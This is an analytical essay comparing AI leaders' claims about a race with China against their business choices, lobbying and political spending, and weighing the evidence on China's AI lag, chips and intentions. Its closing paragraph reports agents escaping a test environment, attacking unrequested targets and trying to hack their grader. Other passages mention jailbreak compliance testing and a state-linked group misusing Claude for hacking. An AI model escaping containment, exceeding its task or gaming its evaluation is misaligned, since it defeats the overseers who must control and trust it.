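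The Abu Dhabi project has a respectable case behind it. The Emirates want AI and can pay for it, so if American companies refuse to build the data centers, Huawei may build them instead. American officials supported the deal, and Washington can attach conditions to the chips. The case rests on the view that America wins the race by spreading its technology, which someone can hold sincerely.

But it doesn't fit well with Altman's 2024 article, which warned that authoritarian governments would use AI to strengthen their hold on power. To act on that warning, OpenAI would have to keep its most important infrastructure out of such governments' reach, or at least explain why this monarchy is an exception. By refusing, it would have given up a wealthy partner and a large amount of computing power when it was short of both. OpenAI seems to use "democratic" to describe the supplier more than the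 customer.

OpenAI's position on export controls changed in a way that made such deals easier. In March 2025, when the UAE was in the middle tier of the diffusion rule, OpenAI proposed moving many more countries to the top tier. The government abandoned the rule in May, the month OpenAI announced its Emirati partnership, and by October 2026 Altman was doubting export controls in general. He may have concluded that controls don't work. But OpenAI has not asked for any chip restriction that would seriously limit where it could build or sell, so its record contains no sacrifice that would count against the commercial explanation.

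Amodei treats handing hardware to autocrats as worse than taking their money. By that standard, OpenAI crossed a line that Anthropic did not. A stricter critic would say both companies enriched autocrats when they had other choices.

### Google, Meta and Musk

In a February 2025 blog post, Hassabis and Manyika called for cooperation with democratic governments on national security. Such work once met resistance inside Google. In 2018, thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014, they insisted that Google keep their technology out of military use.

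By 2025 acting on the claim required less sacrifice and brought larger rewards. That summer the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and in December it made Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, a website for its roughly three million personnel. Hassabis may have changed his mind about military work as the world became more dangerous, which is how he and Manyika explained the new policy, but the policy also removed an obstacle to a growing business. Google is now building an AI center with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, but Hassabis and Manyika never wrote in their post that companies should avoid autocracies, and their claim is so general that Google gives up very little by honoring it.

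Meta makes the more specific claim that America will beat China if the world builds on American open models. In November 2024 Meta allowed American defense agencies and their contractors to use Llama, although its license banned military uses for everyone else. The announcement came a few days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model. Meta gave up almost nothing by opening Llama to the Pentagon, and gained an answer to an embarrassing story. A rule in a license can't stop the Chinese military from using a file it has already downloaded.

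Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen, along with models from Google and OpenAI, to help train a new model. This is ordinary engineering, and it gives some support to Meta's argument that people everywhere build on whatever good open models they can find. It fits less well with the claim that Chinese models spread authoritarian values, unless Meta checked carefully for those values.

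Meta also earned about $18 billion from customers in China in 2024, roughly 11% of its revenue, mostly from companies advertising to people abroad. Its argument about open models doesn't require it to give up this revenue, because selling these ads doesn't help Beijing train AI. A better test of Meta's claim is whether it releases its best models, and by 2026 it planned to keep some of the largest to itself.

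Musk depends on China more directly than the other four. In 2024 Tesla made about half of its cars at its Shanghai factory and earned more than a fifth of its revenue in China. In 2025 it arranged for the voice assistant in its cars in China to use models from DeepSeek and ByteDance. It had little choice, since Chinese regulators must approve any AI model offered to the public. But one of Musk's companies was now helping Chinese laboratories reach customers while another was competing with them.

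If Musk thought a Chinese victory in AI would be a catastrophe, he might be expected to reduce this dependence or at least criticize Beijing, but he has done little of either. In 2023 he compared Taiwan's relationship with China to Hawaii's with the United States, which angered the Taiwanese government. In February 2026 xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful" terms for classified work, and it has planned a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. Musk has seldom used the argument about democracy, so none of this makes him a hypocrite about it. His main claim is that America must build computing power faster, and he has spent heavily on doing so, with a large potential profit.

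### SB 1047 and the price of spreading the message

In 2024 all five companies had to respond to the same California bill, SB 1047, so their positions are unusually easy to compare. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release. Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for the website warning that the bill would help China. He had already written that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance and the West would not. The firm also invests in AI start-ups, many of which build on open models, so it had good commercial reasons to oppose the bill whatever its views on China.

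Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill too. Anthropic first asked for changes, and after legislators made several of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk said that California should probably pass it. Amodei, who had said more about the danger of autocracies than any other leader, was therefore willing to accept a law that would have bound his own company and that its opponents described as a gift to China. The law would also have bound Musk's company, xAI, but xAI was then behind OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and the rules would have affected OpenAI sooner.

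Meta has paid others to make the argument. The *Washington Post* reported in 2022 that Facebook had started the American Edge Project with $4 million. According to Transformer, the group ran advertisements on television and Facebook in 2025 telling Americans that they were in an AI race with China. Some of the money for the Facebook ads would have gone back to Meta. Meta is also one of the country's largest builders of data centers, and the group's chief executive, Doug Kelly, later claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building them. He also claimed that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were "walking right into it".

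The industry then moved into elections. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. The network launched with about $100 million in pledges and plans to help friendly candidates from both parties, according to Fortune (2025). It said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In practice its main goal was a single federal rulebook that would override state laws on AI.

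The network had raised $80.8 million by December 2026, according to Citation Needed's tracker *Leading the Future*. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $50 million of this, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The network spent $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 races. In April it had announced a total of more than $140 million, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but that figure covered affiliated groups, one of which doesn't have to name its donors.

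The super PAC network achieved little with its two most expensive campaigns. It spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The network spent $5.2 million to elect Darline Graham, a Republican, to the Senate from South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

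Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Amodei gave Public First another $1 million. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on campaigns. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores.

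AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports. The cryptocurrency industry spent about twice as much, and the two industries together spent $250 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals. Part of the gap between donations and spending comes from two Meta committees, which together held $65 million and had spent none of it by June.

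Spending $25 million on politics is not necessarily a costly signal of belief, because the donor may get the money back. An executive with $10 billion in shares in an AI company would recover it if a friendlier Congress raised their value by a quarter of one percent. The donations show that the donors badly wanted lighter or more uniform regulation, but not whether they wanted it for America's sake or their own. The advertisements are slightly more informative. Leading the Future attacked Bores over his former employer Palantir's work for the immigration agency, a subject more likely than Chinese AI to anger Democratic voters. It evidently thought the China argument would work better on policymakers in Washington than on voters in Manhattan.

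Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million in all, but in June he told OpenAI's staff that the couple had no plans to give more than the first half. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, he wrote that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes the decision to pressure from employees, some of whom pooled more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. Ten days before Brockman's message, OpenAI had said that no outside political group spoke for it.

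Brockman's retreat is weak evidence that he didn't think the donation was vital to keep China from dominating AI. If he had thought so, his colleagues' unhappiness would have mattered little by comparison. But he might also have retreated because he thought losing good researchers would help China more than a few unfriendly members of Congress would.

### Nvidia draws the opposite conclusion

Nvidia accepts that America is competing with China in AI and concludes that America should sell China chips. It argues that Chinese developers who use its chips learn its software and design their models to run on American hardware. If Washington cuts them off, they buy from Huawei, which uses the revenue to improve its products until it can compete in other countries too. David Sacks made a similar argument, saying that it was better to have Chinese AI run on American chips than to give China a reason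 to build its own. Transformer reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed tighter controls.

Anthropic answered this in July 2025, writing that chip exports would not divert the Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance. If that's right, selling chips helps Chinese developers now without delaying Huawei. The two companies disagree mostly about how China would respond, and neither can settle that by appealing to patriotism.

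Nvidia's sales in China are enough to explain its position on chip controls, whatever it believes about democracy. China and Hong Kong brought it about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, some 13% of its revenue. That interest doesn't make its argument wrong or insincere, just as Anthropic's interest in weaker competitors doesn't discredit the case for controls. Each company asks for the chip policy that would benefit it and says that policy would help America win. But Anthropic has also turned away customers and a government contract. Nvidia has not made a comparable sacrifice for its view of the race, although that view gives it few occasions to make one.

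The table sets the main choices side by side. The amounts that Anthropic gave up are its own estimates.

| Company | What its claim would require | What that would cost | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: customers** | Keep AI from companies that Beijing can command | "Several hundred million dollars" | Stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in 2025 |
| **Anthropic: military** | Help democracies defend themselves without becoming like autocracies | A contract worth up to $200 million, and billions in other business | Supplied the Pentagon, but refused two uses |
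| **Anthropic: investors** | Avoid enriching autocratic governments | Easy access to Gulf capital | Took money from Qatar and Abu Dhabi |
| **OpenAI** | Keep powerful AI out of autocrats' reach | A wealthy partner and a gigawatt of planned computing power | Chose the UAE as the first partner for "democratic AI" |
| **Google** | Work with democratic governments on security | Protests from staff | Dropped its weapons pledge and sold AI to the Pentagon |
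| **Meta** | Release its best models so that the world builds on them | Revenue from models it could sell | Opened Llama to defense users, then planned to keep some of its largest models closed |
| **xAI and Musk** | Build computing power faster than China and depend on it less | Billions in data centers; Tesla's factory and sales in China | Built the data centers and kept Tesla's business in China |
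| **Nvidia, for contrast** | Sell American chips as widely as possible | Nothing, since it would profit | Lobbied to sell chips to China |

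## How well the claims about China hold up

Whether a claim about China is accurate doesn't by itself show why an executive makes it. An executive may sincerely repeat a false rumor, or use a true report to sell something. Accuracy is better evidence of motive when the speaker keeps making a claim after someone has corrected it. In 2017, for example, Altman reportedly spoke of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" and produced no evidence when officials asked for it. His failure to produce evidence is more telling than the error.

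The argument for staying ahead of China mixes three claims: that Chinese AI is close behind, that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI, and that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Each could be true without the others. A private lab in Beijing could nearly match OpenAI without state orders, and a government with no interest in AGI could still use ordinary AI to track dissidents.

### How far behind Chinese models are

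Testers usually measure the gap in months. They find the American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one, and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one scale, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The US government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that a Beijing company, formerly called Zhipu, released in June. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model's hacking skills in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

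| Source | What it covers | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability since 2023 | Seven months on average, ranging from four to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About eight months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About six months overall, four in hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | Four to seven months, down from six to 10 through most of 2025 |
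| Anthropic | General ability, May 2026 | "At least several months" |
| Amodei | General ability | Six to 12 months |

Amodei's estimate overlaps with the independent ones, though it puts America slightly further ahead. An executive who only wanted to frighten Washington would have claimed a smaller lead. But a larger lead also makes it look safer to slow down, which Amodei was arguing for by September 2026. The gap may have started to widen since then. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

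Reports that the two countries are almost level mostly use percentages. The best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best American one in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% and called that "the lowest on record", although Stanford's figure in April had been lower.

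Such percentages depend heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%, a gap of about four points. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78%, a gap of about 36 points. Good models all score near the top of an easy test, which hides the differences between them. Developers can also train on public questions, but not on private ones.

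Popularity rankings can mislead in a similar way. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, outranked the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models. Chinese models have come closer to American ones on everyday requests than on the hardest tasks, which matter most for military power.

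A lag in months also doesn't show how soon China will catch up. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from the previous December, but Anthropic had since given selected partners Mythos Preview. On a test of building software exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. China might match Mythos Preview in six months or in 18. The companies are right that China is close behind, but none of these measurements show that it is about to take the lead.

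### The gap in chips

The gap in computing power is much larger. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic cited an analysis predicting that Huawei's chips would provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper also cited a study that put America's total advantage at about 11 to one.

The comparison with Huawei exaggerates China's weakness in some ways. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and the American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented abroad, and it counts Nvidia chips that go to countries other than America. But it also understates America's lead by leaving out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The 11-to-one figure is a better guide to what each country can train, but it is a forecast that assumes Washington will tighten its controls as Anthropic wants. It is close to the ten to one that Scott Alexander assumed.

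A roughly tenfold advantage in computing power should arguably have produced a lead of more than seven months. Anthropic attributes the small lead to Chinese talent, distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts think Chinese companies have also found a way to build models with fewer resources, with some loss of performance. Anthropic replies that finding efficient methods takes many experiments, which require many chips. Its best evidence is that several Chinese executives have called the shortage of computing power their main constraint. If they wanted Washington to lift the controls, they would have more reason to say that the controls don't work.

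Anthropic's explanation is hard to disprove as long as loopholes remain, because Anthropic can credit the controls if China falls behind and blame evasion if it keeps up. The rule against renting chips abroad, issued in November 2026, allows a fairer test. If officials enforce that rule and the crackdown on distillation continues, the gap should grow toward the 12 to 24 months Anthropic predicted. If the gap is still about seven months in 2028, Chinese efficiency will look like the better explanation.

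### Whether Beijing is racing toward AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has made the best-known case that China's government is not racing to build superintelligence. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book, he argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes this passage and adds that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be inflating the threat.

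*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's point that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks the race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies. OpenAI's early emails support him, because the rival its founders feared was Google. He accepts that AI might eventually give its leader a lasting advantage, so his argument doesn't depend on AGI being impossible or unimportant.

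In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt it is near. They think the leaders instead want companies to adopt AI so that the economy can depend less on cheap exports. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

China's official plans mostly fit this account. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years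 ahead. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, which changed the world without giving one country permanent control of it.

Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, however. The government's use of scarce chips is better evidence. A state project to build AGI would have to gather computing power from many companies, which would be hard to hide, and Transformer reports no concerted effort to do this. The article's author wrote a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they are not independent sources, but Sheehan and the other specialists quoted in the article reached similar conclusions from their own work.

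The chip controls may also be part of the reason Beijing prefers adoption. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that relying entirely on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less money. China's strengths are its factories, its industry data and a large supply of mid-level talent. If a lack of chips is why Beijing puts adoption first, it might change course once it had more. Supporters of export controls could reasonably take this as a reason to keep them.

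The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai) have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to Amadori and colleagues. Chinese companies have spent far less on AGI than American ones, but their access to money is improving. Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, yet its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion within about six months of going public in January 2026.

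The state also shows signs of taking powerful AI more seriously. Amadori and colleagues cite a planned investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that officials had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid traveling to the United States, reportedly for fear that Americans would press them for secrets or detain them. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 both governments were expressing concern about AI's risks. A government that worries about superintelligence takes the possibility seriously, but it might respond with a crash program, stricter rules or talks with Washington. The investment is also ambiguous, because robots are central to the adoption plan too.

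On balance, the evidence suggests that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI and that the government wants China to lead in AI, but that the government has not organized the country around reaching AGI first. This contradicts some of the strongest American claims. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, which would make most sense if China were building such a program too.

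The contradiction is less serious for the companies' published claims. In its paper, Anthropic treats adoption as a separate contest that China might win, and cites the AI+ Initiative as evidence. Its argument requires only that Chinese companies build powerful models and that the party can then take control of them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the party was determined to overtake America by 2030, which roughly matches the target in the 2017 plan. Neither company explicitly said that Beijing was racing to AGI, though a reader could easily get that impression. This vagueness makes it hard to apply the test of whether an executive repeats a claim after being corrected, because critics have mostly corrected a stronger claim than the one in these documents.

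### What the Chinese government does with AI

The claim that a Chinese lead would be dangerous rests partly on what the Chinese government already does. In Xinjiang, the security services have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. Journalists and human rights groups documented this system years before Amodei wrote about it. Anthropic also says that China has sold similar technology to other autocracies, and that its army has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks.

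The evidence on hacking less clearly supports the argument for keeping an American lead. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate most of a hacking campaign against about 30 organizations. America's lead did not prevent the attack, which used an American model, but it did allow Anthropic to detect the hackers and close their accounts. Anthropic couldn't have done that if they had been running a Chinese model on their own computers.

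The government did all this with American models or with models that were behind the best American ones. It would probably use better AI for repression and espionage too, but this also means that keeping China seven months behind won't stop the repression or the espionage. The American lead matters more for abilities that AI doesn't have yet.

Weaker safety practices are another reason to fear a Chinese lead. According to figures in Anthropic's paper, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI also found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model refused most malicious hacking requests, but never refused to build an exploit when the request didn't sound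 malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think Americans underrate China's interest in safety. They point out that Chinese experts, with government support, set up a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes in February 2025, and that the premier announced a plan for global AI governance that summer. These steps show that some officials care about the risks, but not that Chinese companies test their models as thoroughly as American companies do. CAISI's results suggest that at least some of the Chinese companies' safeguards are weaker.

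### Copied models

American laboratories also complain that Chinese companies distill their models. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have condemned the practice. Anthropic cites some Chinese support for the charge. An article in a state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" Chinese laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher described it as a shortcut that saves them from building their own data. A White House office has issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against it.

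The companies would want to stop the copying even if their Chinese competitors were in a democracy. They can reasonably call it unfair, and it helps explain why Chinese models are so close. But copying can only bring a laboratory nearly level with the leader, and it needs some other way to get ahead. If Chinese laboratories depend on copying as much as Anthropic thinks, they are less likely to overtake American ones than its warning suggests.

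### How Chinese officials and researchers answered Amodei

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow itself down and that Washington should keep denying China chips. China's commerce ministry said the essay was more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan observed that the ministry was treating one executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy.

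The state-owned newspaper *Global Times* collected criticism from three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who writes about technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually need China's cooperation, yet openly wanted to hold China back and increase America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, argued that once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

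Xiao was making the same accusation of self-interest that Amodei's American critics make. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, had told Axios in July that American AI executives would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. The threat was real, since Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3 for much less than the American models it rivaled. But Krikorian's accusation is too broad, because OpenAI, Google and Meta signed a letter in favor of open models that month, and Amodei opposed banning them.

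Xiang's objection is harder to answer. Anthropic argues that talks with China will go best when America has a large lead, much as a country might negotiate arms limits from a position of strength. This could be right, but Beijing would have to cooperate in a slowdown while accepting that it will stay behind, and a Chinese official who agreed with Amodei about the danger of AI might still refuse to do that.

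China wants American chips, and calling the controls hegemony may help it get them, so the ministry's reaction is not neutral evidence about Amodei's motives or about how Beijing would behave in private. The *Global Times* was also unlikely to print a researcher who agreed with Amodei. Earlier in 2026, the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks about AI despite similar public hostility.

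### Whether talk of a race creates one

The idea that talk of an AI race could itself be dangerous is older than ChatGPT. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) credits it to a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned of risks from the story of a race as well as from a real one. One danger is that each side comes to see ethical safeguards as obstacles. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* also says that a race had long existed in practice by then, so even in 2019 it was hard to tell how much of the rivalry came from talking about it.

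According to this argument, American leaders say that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else, and that it must be America. This makes Chinese officials who had doubted AGI worry that the Americans may know something they don't, or may at least act on the belief. The officials give their laboratories more money and loosen the rules. American leaders then cite this as proof that China was racing all along.

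The mistake would be hard to notice afterward, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose China has a 20% chance of starting a crash program if Washington stays calm, and a 50% chance if Washington declares a race. The declaration then accounts for 30 of the 50 percentage points. An official who later discovered a Chinese program would feel vindicated, but in three cases out of five his own government would have provoked it.

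Some evidence suggests that American talk affects people in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that one Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. Chinese officials also have little reason to expect a change after the next American election. Abiri quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying at Altman's 2025 hearing that they wanted to beat China.

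The main evidence against the argument is that American politicians and companies have talked about a race since 2017, yet Beijing still put adoption first in 2026. If talk were enough to start a Chinese crash program, it probably would have by now. China also began subsidizing its chip industry years before the 2022 export controls, so it didn't need American hostility to want independence from American suppliers.

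American actions may alarm Beijing more than American rhetoric does. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tougher American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. American models can have a similar effect. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had suddenly mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic quotes the remark in its 2028 paper as evidence of America's advantage, but the remark also expresses the kind of fear that could persuade a government to start racing. Much of that fear would remain if executives stopped talking about China but kept releasing such models.

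Anthropic and these critics agree that a close race would be dangerous, but disagree about how China would respond to falling further behind. Anthropic expects a large lead to deter aggression and persuade Beijing to negotiate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold, even though it doesn't appear to be racing now. Neither prediction has been properly tested. Since 2023 China's lag has averaged only seven months, though it peaked at 14, which is within the range Anthropic wants. The commerce ministry's reply to Amodei is slight evidence for the critics' view. It also suggests that Beijing treats what the head of a leading AI company writes about China as a sign of American policy, whatever his reasons.

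## How the framing changed between 2023 and 2026

In June 2023, Altman could still ask a Chinese audience for help, three years before China's commerce ministry denounced Amodei's plan to slow AI down. He spoke by video link to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute. He said that countries needed to cooperate more as AI grew more powerful, and that China had "some of the best AI talent in the world". He hoped its researchers would contribute to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

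Speakers usually flatter their hosts, so the speech is weak evidence on its own. But less than four weeks earlier, Altman had told the Senate that America should help set standards that other countries would join. He stressed American leadership more to the senators and cooperation more to the Chinese researchers, but the two are compatible. OpenAI also had very little to lose by talking about cooperation at the time, since it didn't offer ChatGPT in China and no Chinese model came close to GPT-4.

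Soon after visiting China, Musk said that senior officials had discussed AI's risks with him and planned to regulate the technology. In July 2023 he told two members of Congress, in a live audio discussion on his social network, that China was willing to work on international rules. He said he had warned the officials that a superintelligence might run China in place of the Communist Party. Musk saw the party's grip on power as a reason to expect China to cooperate, while Amodei later treated it as the main reason to fear a Chinese lead.

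Musk admitted he had business interests in China. He also overstated the news about regulation. Chinese regulators had published draft chatbot rules in April, before his visit, and those rules were largely about censorship.

The five leaders also had to decide whether to sign two public appeals that year. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter criticized an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and didn't mention China. Of the five, only Musk signed. He had registered xAI that month, and it had no model to pause. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

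In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, but Musk and Zuckerberg did not. The statement did not commit its signatories to any action.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay Beijing attacked, Amodei (2026) explained why he had not favored slowing down earlier. He wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but he made it three years later, when he needed to explain why he had come to want a slowdown.

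In 2023, Zuckerberg came closest to the race framing. At a closed Senate meeting that September, he defended open models by saying it was better for American companies to set the standard.

### Each leader compared with himself

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman** | Asks for licenses, American leadership and global standards; invites Chinese help | Either democracies or autocracies will shape AI | Opposes approval before release; OpenAI ties its requests to China | Defends open models; proposes a US-China deal; doubts export controls |
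| **Amodei** | Wants a secure supply chain so that America has room for strict tests | Proposes the entente strategy | Names China and urges tighter chip controls | Wants a chip ban and limits on governments; from September, also pacing |
| **Hassabis** | Signs the extinction statement | No major statement on China | "Democracies should lead" | Says Amodei's direction "is correct" |
| **Zuckerberg** | Signs neither appeal; wants American companies to set the standard | Says closed models wouldn't stop Chinese spies | Wants the world to build on American open models | Rejects a coordinated slowdown |
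| **Musk** | Signs the pause letter; expects China to cooperate on rules | Supports California's SB 1047 | Doubts DeepSeek's account of its chips | Predicts China will lead in computing power; backs Amodei's plan |

Amodei has kept the same basic argument longer than the other executives, under two presidents with opposite views on regulation. In July 2023 he wanted a secure supply chain to give America "breathing room" for strict standards, and in September 2026 he wanted to deny China chips so that American companies would have room to slow down.

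Altman's emphasis has changed the most, from common standards to beating China and then back to a deal. Hassabis and Musk have said too little about China to show a clear pattern.

### January 2025: a new president and a new Chinese model

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office. A change in what the leaders said that spring could be a response to either event. Their statements from the weeks before January 20 help distinguish the two explanations.

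On January 13, 2025, OpenAI warned in its "economic blueprint" that about $175 billion in global investment funds would flow to China-backed projects if America failed to attract the money. DeepSeek's R1 can't have prompted the warning, because it came out a week later. Trump had won the election two months earlier, so a new audience in Washington is a better explanation, though Altman had already contrasted democratic with authoritarian AI while Biden was president.

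Before R1, Amodei had already urged Trump to strengthen chip controls, in an early January *Wall Street Journal* article written with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. After R1, Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had considered DeepSeek the likely leader in China for over a year. He said three to five American companies could build models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company could too.

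By Amodei's own account, R1 slightly changed his estimate of the competition, but his essay on DeepSeek that month made clear that it hadn't changed his policy.

The other leaders mostly interpreted R1 in ways that supported what they already wanted. Altman publicly called it impressive for its price and said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor". Less than two months later, OpenAI warned the White House about the dangers of building on DeepSeek's models. The two views are compatible, but they were presented to different audiences. Zuckerberg told investors that the world would adopt one open-source standard and that it should be American. Musk agreed with a claim that DeepSeek had far more chips than it admitted. Hassabis said R1 was probably the best work he had seen from China but contained no new scientific advance.

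The change of president had a clearer effect, mostly on what the companies asked for and how they phrased it. Anthropic told the new administration that America "must take decisive action to maintain technological leadership", according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Its main request, tighter chip controls, had not changed. OpenAI changed both its requests and its wording. By May 2025, Altman was calling government approval of models disastrous, two years after proposing it. The shift had begun under Biden, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. But that was a state bill, and OpenAI said then that regulation should be federal.

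### The alarm of September 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. They attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that was grading them. This became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts many of the world's open models). It hurt nobody and did little damage.

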